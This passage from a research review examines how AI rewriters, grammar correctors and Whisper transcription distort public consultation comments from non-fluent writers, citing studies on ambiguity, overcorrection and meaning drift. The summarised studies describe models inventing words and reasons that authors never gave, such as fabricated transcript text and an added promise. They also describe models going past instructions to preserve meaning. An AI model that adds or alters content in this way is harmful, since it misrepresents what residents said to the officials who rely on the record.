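When GPT-4 wrote out the readings itself, crowdworkers judged it correct on 32% of a sample of 50, compared with about 90% for the readings in the dataset. On true-or-false questions about what a sentence could mean, it scored 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, its answers were inconsistent, accepting that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could mean only the first and that it could mean only the second.

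Liu and colleagues also had an older model, InstructGPT, paraphrase political claims. It rewrote the claim that the market crashed when President Obama was elected as a claim that the market "reacted immediately" to the election, which turns a sequence of events into cause and effect. Another claim put Rhode Island "almost dead last" for the time that murderers must serve before parole. That could mean the shortest time or the longest, and InstructGPT paraphrased it as the longest.

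Two years later, small open models were still poor at this. For *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) swapped words in 40 ambiguous sentences to make a set of 1,529, of which 671 were ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" leaves open who has the telescope, but changing "telescope" to "book" removes the doubt. They asked four models, each with about seven billion parameters, whether each sentence was ambiguous. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for ambiguous sentence structure, from 0.27 to 0.49 for words with several meanings, and from 0.25 to 0.78 for words that sound alike. Many errors were false alarms, because most of the models tended to answer yes, and one, Gemma, almost always did.

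The models' internal states were more informative than their answers. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. At some positions in the sentence, the probes separated ambiguous from unambiguous variants with at least 0.9 accuracy. This suggests that a model can hold information about ambiguity that doesn't appear in its answer. But most of the ambiguous variants mention optical instruments, such as binoculars, so the probes may partly have learned to detect those. A probe would need to work on very different sentences before an organiser could use it to screen comments.

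In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. Only two models beat the 0.58 that a program would have scored by always answering "not ambiguous". Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most models' answers more balanced but did not solve the problem. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly gave two readings of a phrase, "all the damaged machinery" and "the completely damaged machinery", but then classified the phrase as unambiguous because one reading was more usual. Mo and colleagues call this error *premature ambiguity resolution*.

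They also had models translate ambiguous sentences into English 50 times each to see which meaning a model settles on when nobody mentions ambiguity. One Chinese phrase, for example, can describe a cat that protects its owner or tell someone to protect the owner's cat. The researchers compared *base* models, trained only to predict text, with *instruction-tuned* versions, trained further to follow requests.

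| Model | The cat protects its owner | Protect the owner's cat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 100% |

The two tuned models gave opposite meanings, and neither varied in 50 attempts. An organiser who tested a rewriter by running it repeatedly would find that consistency reassuring, but switching to a larger model from the same family could produce the opposite meaning.

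The pattern held across the dataset. Mo and colleagues measured the spread of meanings with *semantic entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of translations with the *i*th meaning. It is zero when all the translations mean the same thing. Tuning cut the average for Qwen3-8B from 1.25 to 0.39. Organisers who rewrite comments will normally use tuned models, because they need one that follows instructions.

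Some preferences were strong even before tuning. One phrase could mean either that someone protects the weak or that the weak protect others. At least 92% of every model's translations had the weak being protected, and none had them protecting others. Mo and colleagues attribute this to how often people write about protecting the weak. The models would then have learned the preference from ordinary text. It could easily lead a model to misread a comment from a disabled resident who looks after the neighbours.

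General words may survive AI rewriting better than ambiguous ones. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, 2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged pairs of words. "Mango" and "papaya" became one invented fruit word, while unrelated pairs such as "marmalade" and "structure" became words with two separate meanings. Inside the models, context narrowed the words with two meanings to one of them, but the fruit word stayed general. This suggests that a rewriter would be more likely to pick a meaning for "no more house" than to turn "transport" into "buses", though the evidence is weak because these models were tiny and only predicted text.

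### Rephrasing removes the evidence

The most direct evidence about rewriting comes from work on detecting ambiguous questions. A common method is to have a model rephrase a question in several ways and check whether the answers differ. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that this method is self-defeating, because a model has to interpret a question to rephrase it, and the new wording tends to carry only that interpretation.

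AUROC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a set of questions about photographs, AUROC was 0.708 with small mechanical word changes and 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions. The model's answers to the paraphrased questions also varied less than its repeated answers to the original ones, so the paraphrasing hid ambiguity that had been detectable.

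Tight instructions helped only partly. Chen and colleagues gave a model fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and compared the results with those of a simple program that followed the same rules. The model's versions gave scores 0.01 to 0.04 lower on all four datasets. The datasets contained questions rather than public comments, and the models were fairly small. But a rewriter performs the same operation, so an organiser who wants to find ambiguous comments should look for them before rewriting.

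Simply asking these models whether a question was ambiguous worked little better than guessing, with average scores of 0.49 to 0.58. Larger models do better when told to look for ambiguity. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.92 at finding ambiguities that the researchers had planted in business tasks. However, the researchers told the models that each task contained exactly three ambiguities and gave them a list of the possible types, information that a rewriter working through thousands of comments doesn't have.

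Strong models can also use context to work out what an ambiguous word means. Ekekezie (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* with cases like that of a patient whose dose has gone from 15 mg to 20 mg and may now rise to 25 mg. If the patient reacts badly to the increase, the "previous dose" to return to is 20 mg, but the form's "previous dose" field still contains 15 mg. Models had to judge whether a reviewer had interpreted the ambiguous word correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with its reasoning switched off, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 throughout.

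Those results rest on only ten basic examples, but they matter for an organiser who is tempted to save money by turning reasoning off. They are less relevant to the student housing comment, because Ekekezie's cases always contained the facts needed to find the right answer, and reasoning can't recover a fact that the participant left out.

### Asking the author or listing the readings

A short question, such as "Do you want more student housing or less?", would clarify the housing comment. Models seldom ask such questions unless told to. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave models ambiguous requests from simulated users, each with a particular intended meaning. By default, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually guessed in their first reply. The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask when it detected ambiguity, and also tried a prompt refined using the mistakes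 in 600 earlier conversations. These are the averages per conversation for factual questions.

| GPT-5.4 | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Length of conversation | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (weighted score) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |

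Telling the model to ask questions removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversation and added many needless questions. For chart requests, the same instruction lengthened conversations less, from 1.83 to 2.30, and raised the share without faults from 20% to 30%.

Unlike simulated users, real participants may get annoyed by clarifying questions and close the page. In a consultation, the least fluent writers would get the most questions, and some of them will have written only five words because they find writing hard. Tapping one of two or three answers would be easier for them than filling in another empty box. Organisers also have to ask before the participant leaves.

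Asking only about ambiguous comments would reduce the burden, but it requires a good way to detect them. In an error analysis of one of Chen and colleagues' stronger results, their method missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones as ambiguous.

An organiser could list both readings of the housing comment without consulting its author, and count it as 0.745 of an objection and 0.255 of a complaint about shortage. Over 100 such comments, the totals would be right if the prior was right. The prior would at least be on the record as a number, so a student union could challenge it.

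A list can also introduce new meanings. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes identified ambiguity where people did not and generated implausible readings to support it. Human checkers may not catch these. Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers accepted 97% of genuine readings, but also 47% of decoys made by machine-translating sentences into Yorùbá and back. Some decoys may have been fair paraphrases, but people find it hard to rule out a plausible reading they are shown.

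The easiest option is to mark the comment as unclear and leave it as the participant wrote it. That avoids a false record, but if the next step in the pipeline skips unclear comments, the non-fluent participants drop out of the results. It works only if a person reads the comments the software sets aside.

### Words that nobody spoke

If organisers transcribe a public hearing with speech recognition, the software can fill gaps before any AI rewriting begins. One widely used system is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes the part that writes the transcript as a language model that works from encoded audio. When the sound gives it little to go on, "the prior takes over" and it writes fluent text. The transcript of a silence should be empty, but Whisper often fails to stop generating text.

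Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured whom this affects in *Careless Whisper*. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can make speech slow and halting. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

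To find invented text, the researchers hand-checked clips where the two runs differed by several words and the transcript was longer than what the person had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter" and then was silent. Both transcripts began with a slightly wrong version of this and then filled the silence with text that often follows such a sentence in writing. They continued like a recipe, one with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with an egg wash.

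In all, 187 clips (1.4%) produced invented phrases or sentences. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Among speakers matched for age, gender, race, first language, education, sight and hearing, the gap was wider, with rates of 1.8% and 1.1%. These figures are probably too low, because the method missed any invention that came out the same in both runs.

Silence or very faint sound filled 41% of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia and 15% of the average clip from the comparison group. In a statistical model that also included the number of words and the speaker's background, clips with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain inventions. Going from 15% to 41% silence raises the estimated odds of an invention by about 28%. Aphasia was still associated with more inventions in this model, though the evidence was weaker, so pauses probably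 don't explain the whole difference. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and non-native speakers could face the same problem, but did not test this.

The researchers judged 38% of the faulty transcripts to be harmful, for example because they added violence or false facts about a person. In one example, which could have come from a hearing about a dangerous road, a speaker said they were sometimes scared of the traffic and trailed off after "the cars, some". Whisper continued with "some men are homeless" and a garbled remark about illness. A council that relied on the transcript would have recorded a fear of homeless people.

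*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) also found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In a woman's account of her mother's death, Whisper added, in German, "My wife, whom I loved so much."

### What later versions have fixed

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. That December, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips for which it had invented text, and it did so again for only 12. Nine of the 12 were among the 92 clips from speakers with aphasia, and three were among the 95 from the comparison group. The numbers are small, but the update seems to have helped fluent speakers more. Five other companies' speech recognisers invented nothing comparable on the same clips, though the comparison somewhat favours them because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed.

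In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) retrained Whisper to write down exactly what people say, including hesitations. Their training data included some recordings of pure noise with empty transcripts. On the AphasiaBank files that had caused problems, the retrained model produced no harmful inventions. It got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings, which they fixed by deleting any word timed at less than a twentieth of a second.

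Organisers can also reduce the problem without retraining the model. In the main trial of *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), Whisper ran with a setting designed to stop it inventing words during silence, and it added no words after the end of the recordings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of the phrases that Whisper most often invents. Software can use the list to remove these phrases from transcripts, but it can also delete a phrase that somebody really said.

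In September 2026, Zolkepli reported that Whisper's standard large-v3 model still wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of silence or background hum (61.9%). Retraining it on silent clips and computer-generated speech containing the commonly invented phrases cut this to one clip. On real recordings without a voice, the retrained model still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9% before retraining.

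Zolkepli included the spoken phrases because training on silence alone can teach a model to ignore speech. One version of Whisper trained this way wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips. But when a synthetic voice spoke the phrases, it recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. People who stammer or search for words often repeat themselves, so a public body that chose this version to avoid invented testimony could lose some of what these people actually said.

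In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) changed Whisper's internal activity while it ran, without retraining it. They found the directions in which this activity differed between non-speech clips that produced text and those that did not, then subtracted those directions. Doing this for every clip cut the average rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 31.31% to 2.44%. Doing it only for clips that Whisper had already rated as likely non-speech cut the rate to 3.74% and discarded fewer clips of real speech, though it still discarded between 0.4% and 10% of them, depending on the model and test set.

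Those speech clips came from audiobooks, whose readers rarely stop in the middle of a sentence. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala did not test speakers with aphasia, for whom the share of real speech lost could be higher. They recommend keeping doubtful segments and having them transcribed again or sending them to a human listener.

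## Learners' English corrected beyond its errors

Many participants write in a second language. Computer scientists have long studied how to correct such writing, in a field called *grammatical error correction*. It is mostly used in teaching, where a program corrects a learner's sentence and the learner compares the two versions. An AI rewriter does similar work on a public comment, but the author often never sees the result.

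### One sentence corrected two ways

A *minimal edit* repairs only clear errors and keeps the author's phrasing. A *fluency edit* also rephrases the sentence to make it sound natural. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) illustrates the difference with a learner's sentence: "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it."

- With minimal edits, it becomes "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it."
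- With fluency edits, it becomes "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it."

The minimal edit leaves an odd sentence, and a reader still has to work out what "dragged" means. In the fluency edit, people are compelled. But the learner may have meant "drawn", which is milder, because customers who feel drawn to a product can still choose not to buy it. In a comment on advertising rules, resolving that ambiguity would have some political significance.

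Napoles and colleagues nevertheless argued for fluency edits. The field was developing its systems on a single test set of minimal edits, so systems scored well for sentences that were grammatical but that no native speaker would write. The researchers also thought fluency edits made the learner's meaning clearer. Some sentences need a broader rewrite to make any sense. In a piece about the 2006 World Cup, one learner wrote "as many conch wanna term work". A human corrector worked out that "conch" meant "coaches" and wrote that many coaches wanted teamwork.

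To support this kind of correction, they took 1,511 sentences from the TOEFL English exam and had crowdworkers correct each one four times. They asked the crowdworkers to make the English natural but to change as little as possible. On average, the crowdworkers inserted, deleted or replaced 13 characters per sentence, more than twice the figure for any of the four older datasets.

The correctors also changed less grammatical sentences more, with a correlation of −0.41 between a sentence's grammaticality score and the number of characters changed. Even careful human correctors therefore alter the weakest writers' texts most. This is partly unavoidable, because more errors need more repairs. But repairing a garbled phrase also means guessing what it meant, and the correctors often wrote different things. Their versions of a sentence differed from one another by 15 characters on average, slightly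 more than they differed from the original.

### Scoring a correction

Researchers usually score a system by comparing its edits with a human corrector's edits, called the *reference*. *Precision* is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference edits that the system made.

An example comes from Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. A learner wrote that when "the semester start", students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling". The human corrector made two edits, changing "start" to "starts" and "away from" to "over". One version from a Llama model had four edits. It also wrote "starts", but it changed "can not" to "can't", put "the" before "beach" and gave "travelling" its American spelling. Only one of its four edits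 matches the reference, so precision *P* is 1/4. It found one of the two reference edits, so recall *R* is 1/2. The usual overall score is

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R),

which gives 0.28, or 28 on the 0–100 scale that many of these studies use. If the model had changed only "start", precision would have been 1 and the score 83.

F0.5 treats precision as twice as important as recall. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, explain that the field considers a wrong correction worse than a missed error. Teachers have another reason for restraint. According to Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, guidelines ask correctors to help learners express what they are trying to say, because telling them to say something else may discourage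 them. Precision matters even more in a consultation, because an official can often understand a comment despite a missed error, but has no sign that a correction is wrong if it reads well.

The score depends on the reference, though, and the human corrector of the semester sentence may have been wrong. The learner wrote that students "can't get away from" the sunshine, probably meaning that they find it hard to leave. The corrector changed this to "can't get over", which means that they are amazed by it. That edit changes the meaning more than anything the model did, yet the model gets a lower score for keeping the learner's phrase.

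### How much current models overcorrect

*Overcorrection*, or changing text that contained no error, was already a known fault of early chatbots. In *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (2023), human evaluators found that ChatGPT overcorrected more than three other systems did. A year later, Davis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did well on fluency edits but worse than several open models on minimal edits.

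Newer models still overcorrect. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and return correct sentences unchanged. On a standard test set of English essays, only about 53% of Gemini's edits matched the reference corrections.

The other 47% may still be good English. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 edits by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two language models judged the edits, and human evaluators settled their disagreements. The judges rated 74% of the edits at least as good as the reference. Precision therefore understates the quality of the corrections. But an edit can be good English and still be unnecessary, and nobody asked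 the learners what they had meant.

Labib and colleagues also broke the edits down by type. Judged against the reference, only 7% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's spelling corrections were wrong, compared with a little over 50% of its adjective and adverb insertions. The two other models did no better on these insertions. Labib and colleagues blame training text full of explicit description, which they say creates a "pressure toward elaboration" even where the original was correct. In a public comment, such an edit can turn a resident's "dangerous" junction into an "extremely dangerous" one.

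They also report how often models wrongly replaced one conjunction with another, the listed category closest to added coherence. The rates run from 0% for GPT-4o to 67% for DeepSeek-V3, but judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about seven such errors to correct, which is far too few to compare the models.

### Training a model to leave text alone

Telling the model to make only minimal changes is an incomplete remedy. When Karpo and Chernodub did this, F0.5 rose by 1 to 11 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports large shifts in meaning even when a model editing essays was given such an instruction.

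Staruch and colleagues instead used training to limit overcorrection. Developers of older systems often removed error-free sentences from the training data because those systems corrected too little. Language models correct too much, so Staruch and colleagues put such sentences back and then added more. In their best method, Gemma-2-9b trains first on sentences with errors and finally on sentences that are already correct, from which it can learn only to change nothing. These are its results on development data.

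| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7% | 58.8% | 60.3 |
| The original mix, about two-thirds with errors | 69.0% | 57.1% | 66.2 |
| The mix, plus each corrected sentence as an example of correct text | 71.4% | 53.4% | 66.9 |
| Sentences with errors, then only correct ones | 73.5% | 50.1% | 67.2 |
| The same, with a stronger final stage | 78.9% | 31.8% | 60.9 |

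Precision rises and recall falls from the top row of the table to the bottom. The model in the last row makes few unnecessary changes but misses two-thirds of the errors. On the separate test set, a larger Gemma model trained with the best method reached 82.3% precision and an F0.5 of 78.7.

This kind of training need not take many examples. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a language research centre at Lancaster University, describes a study by Sumner and Dillon of 1,000 short essays by Korean writers. GPT-4o kept overcorrecting however they worded the prompt, but fine-tuning it on about 500 examples gave most of the available benefit. A public body could produce that many corrected comments itself, much as the Grand Débat researchers did.

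### Voting on the edits

Goto and colleagues limit a model's edits without training it. They have it correct the same sentence eight times, with some randomness, and list the edits in each version. The program then applies to the learner's sentence only the edits that appear in at least τ versions. This should work if a model repairs a real error in the same way nearly every time but varies its stylistic changes. In the semester example, all four of the model's edits appeared in at least four versions, but only "starts" appeared in seven.

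The researchers set the agreement threshold, τ, separately for each dataset. For web text with few errors, all eight versions had to agree. This raised Llama-3.1-8b's precision from 19.8% to 37.9% and its F0.5 from 22.9 to 36.9, while recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. On the English essays, F0.5 rose from 54.0 to 63.1.

Voting worked less well on texts that needed heavy correction. It lowered all three models' scores on a German dataset with nearly three changed words per sentence, but improved scores on a Czech dataset with almost as many errors. Overall, the method seems least helpful for writers whose texts a model is likely to change heavily.

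It also can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always chooses the same reading of an ambiguous phrase, as some of Mo and colleagues' models did, that reading will win every vote even when it is wrong. A reason that the model adds is more likely to be voted out, because the program counts only identical edits and the model would probably word the reason differently each time.

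*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes the opposite approach of letting a model overcorrect on purpose to catch more errors, then correcting its output. When the researchers simply prompted a language model to do the second step, overall performance fell. An organiser has reason, then, to be wary of asking one model to undo another's overcorrections.

### Longer prompts and larger batches

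Karpo and Chernodub came close to the fine-tuned result with prompting alone. They asked for minimal edits, gave eight examples and listed 25 kinds of error that the model could correct. They also sent 15 sentences in each request instead of one. Together these steps raised Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision on the test set from 53.3% to 74.1%.

Next, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the prompt under the researchers' guidance. It made one change at a time and kept only those that improved the score on development data. For Google's models, it replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. Gemini's precision then reached 82.3%, and its F0.5 score reached 78.3, compared with 78.7 for the fine-tuned Gemma.

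The researchers batched sentences to save time and money, but batching unexpectedly also led the model to change fewer of them. Gemini left 33.8% of sentences untouched with one sentence per request and 50.5% with 120. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention too thinly for stylistic polishing, but they did not test this. Larger batches also left more awkward phrasing in place.

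The extra sentences were unrelated to one another, so they gave the model no clues to what a learner meant. In a consultation, a batch would contain many people's comments on the same subject. Karpo and Chernodub acknowledge that results might differ for text on a shared topic. They don't discuss the risk that a reason from one resident's comment could turn up in the rewrite of another's.

A prompt that works well for one model can also make another perform worse. In *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?* (2026), an optimised prompt gave Gemini 3.1-Pro the best result, an F0.5 of 69.2, but lowered Claude Opus's score from 63.7 to 58.0. An organiser who switches models would need to retest the prompt.

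### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

Most overcorrections in these studies seem to be changes of wording. Karpo and Chernodub describe synonym swaps, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses, and one recurring false correction in the Ukrainian study was reformatted dialogue. None of the benchmarks has a category for new arguments. Under F0.5, an unwanted American spelling and an invented reason each count as one false edit. A remedy could therefore score much better by removing every unwanted spelling, even if it left every invented reason in place.

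Some researchers do treat meaning separately from grammar. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) lists preserving it as a requirement of its own. The clearest measurement is in *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023), a study of Swedish in which people rated corrections out of 4 for grammar, fluency and preserved meaning. GPT-3 nearly matched human fluency edits on grammar, scoring 3.7 against 3.9. On meaning it scored 3.4 against 3.9, and this fell to 3.1 against 3.9 for the sentences with the most errors. The human correctors preserved the meaning of those sentences as well as they did elsewhere, so it was still recoverable despite the errors.

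GPT-3 is out of date, and current models surely understand broken sentences better. But Karpo and Chernodub did no human evaluation, so their results can't show how much better. The best recent evidence comes from *Accurate but Natural?* by Woollaston, Flanagan and Ogata (2026). They collected 3,830 short English texts from 120 Japanese pupils aged 14 to 16 and had a Gemma model correct each one twice. One prompt allowed only literal repairs, and the other asked for natural, idiomatic English "WITHOUT adding or removing content".

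| Version | Words | Sentences | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' texts | 150,654 | 18,562 | 8.1 |
| Literal correction | 154,478 | 18,871 | 8.2 |
| Idiomatic revision | 182,671 | 12,998 | 14.1 |

The literal corrections lengthened the pupils' texts by 2.5%, and the idiomatic revisions lengthened them by 21%. The revisions had about a third fewer sentences than the literal corrections, and subordinate clauses, such as those beginning with "because", rose from 59 to 86 per 10,000 words. Woollaston and colleagues note that the model introduced more explicit connectors and elaborated ideas. Some of these connectors will only have made an obvious link explicit, but joining short sentences in this way can also add coherence that the original text lacked.

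One pupil described breaking a pair of glasses and being scolded, and wrote, "I reflected. but I broke it again." In the idiomatic revision, the pupil promises their mother to be more careful and thinks the lesson has been learned. The lesson is a fair guess at what "reflected" meant, but the pupil never mentioned a promise. The literal correction left "I reflected" unchanged.

Woollaston and colleagues checked for changes of meaning by comparing embeddings of the original and revised texts. They read only the texts with a similarity below 0.5, found that all were spam, insults or other invalid entries, and concluded that the pupils' meaning had remained intact. The revision with the invented promise scored 0.904, above the average of 0.843, so an organiser who screened rewritten comments in the same way would have approved it too.

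## Essays and posts edited under orders to keep the meaning

An organiser who worries about invented reasons will probably add a line to the prompt telling the model to keep the author's meaning. Several studies from 2026 tested models with this kind of instruction on student essays, personal stories, social media posts and sentences from scientific papers. Most of the original writers were fluent, so these studies can show that models change meaning despite the instruction, but not whether they change it more for non-fluent writers.

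### Student essays on self-driving cars

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars in the style of an opinion piece for a local newspaper. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, researchers gave the first drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

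They embedded every draft and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to plot the drafts on a flat map. An arrow from each first draft to its revision shows how far the essay moved and in which direction. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were longer and pointed roughly the same way, into a part of the map that contained no student essays. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so the map can't distinguish a new argument from a new tone.

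The researchers also compared the words in each pair of drafts. Let *P* and *Q* be the shares of each word in the two drafts, and let *M* be the average of *P* and *Q*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all the words. It is zero when both drafts use the same words in the same proportions, and it rises as their vocabularies diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, which moved the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision. The measure ignores word order and treats a harmless synonym in the same way as a new claim, so a high score shows heavy rewording but not necessarily a change of meaning.

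The most striking results come from a prompt that the researchers call "minimal". With it, the models' average divergence was between 0.57 and 0.62. The frequency of pronouns fell by 31–56% and that of adjectives rose by 40–87%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The paper describes this prompt as asking for only the necessary corrections, but the wording in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which a model could obey while replacing every sentence. The figures therefore show what models do when asked for a rewrite of about the same length, which is closer to what an organiser would ask for. They aren't evidence that models ignore a request for minimal edits.

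Another prompt asked the models to revise only for grammar. When they also had the expert's comments, GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.042 on one version of the map and Gemini by 0.033. Without the comments, the distances fell to 0.013 and 0.012. The comments criticised claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so much of the change probably came from asking the models to fix only the grammar while showing them problems with the argument. A consultation rewriter would not normally receive an expert's critique, so it should do less damage if asked to fix only the grammar.

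Some grammar edits still changed a student's position. One student wrote that the "perks" did not outweigh the "persistent cons", and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently", and that the transition would last until production costs fell. These additions were not in the passage, though they may have come from elsewhere in the essay or from the expert.

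Claude also reversed the student's reason. It wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is a reason to adopt the cars, just before a conclusion against them. Someone who read only the edited passage would think the student was more certain and worse at arguing than they were.

### An essay trial with a chatbot

The same paper reports a separate trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and 55 to have GPT-4o-mini available for whatever help they wanted. They then classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users. For the other 28, the model had written less than 40% of the essay, or none of it.

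GPT-4o classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as those who wrote without AI, but rated them less creative and much less in their own voice.

Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but those with access chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem but dilute any effect of heavy use. The trial also resembles consultation rewriting less than the student essays do, because many heavy users had no draft for the model to preserve. Its most useful finding for organisers is that people can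 be satisfied with a text that doesn't sound like them.

### Losing the first person

The models' versions of the student essays scored higher for analytic language in LIWC, a program that counts words in various categories. A high analytic score is meant to indicate formal, logical thinking, but the program calculates it from common function words, and pronouns lower it. Deleting "I" can therefore raise the score without improving the argument.

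AI rewriting often removes personal material along with personal pronouns. One student joked that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*, and Gemini removed the reference to the film when asked to expand the essay. In the trial, heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion in their essays than people who wrote alone.

Suppose a resident writes, "I cross there with my son every morning and the cars dont stop," and a rewriter returns, "Drivers frequently fail to stop at the crossing, which endangers children." The original tells the council how the resident knows about the problem, and an official could ask them what time it is worst. The rewrite may seem better reasoned because it sounds more like a finding and adds a consequence, but it leaves out the resident's firsthand experience. It makes a general claim instead, and an official might reasonably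 ask for figures to support it, which the resident is unlikely to have.

Newer models also cut some first-person pronouns. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. When the prompt asked for an improved story "while preserving its meaning", first-person pronouns became 8.6% less frequent and contractions 31.4% less frequent. The drop in pronouns is much smaller than in the student essays, but the essay figure covers all pronouns, and personal stories are hard to tell without "I".

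The narrators also shifted from recounting events to reflecting on them. Phrases such as "I walked" and "I saw" became rarer, while "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common. A model that adds "I now realize" may give the narrator a lesson they never drew, as in the Japanese pupil's story about the broken glasses.

Another prompt, to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, reduced the average change across 13 style features by 32%, but most features still moved in the same direction as before. It reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10–15%, among the smallest improvements. Van Nuenen suggests that such an instruction is better at stopping a model from embellishing a text than from removing things.

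The rewritten stories contained fewer causal connectives, such as "because" and "therefore", even when the prompt asked for the author's voice. This counts against the idea that rewriting always adds coherence. The models used more abstract nouns, such as "realization". The Japanese pupils' short, separate sentences gained connectors, but the storytellers may already have used "because" freely, so a model may move both kinds of text towards a similar standard. The Grand Débat prompt also asked for a single underlying argument, which a request to improve a story does not. Organisers should therefore expect the amount of added coherence to depend on the prompt and on how connected the original was.

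van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites changed mainly style, because their average embedding similarity to the originals was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, since the revision that gave the Japanese pupil an invented promise scored 0.904 on a similar measure.

### Posts that change sides

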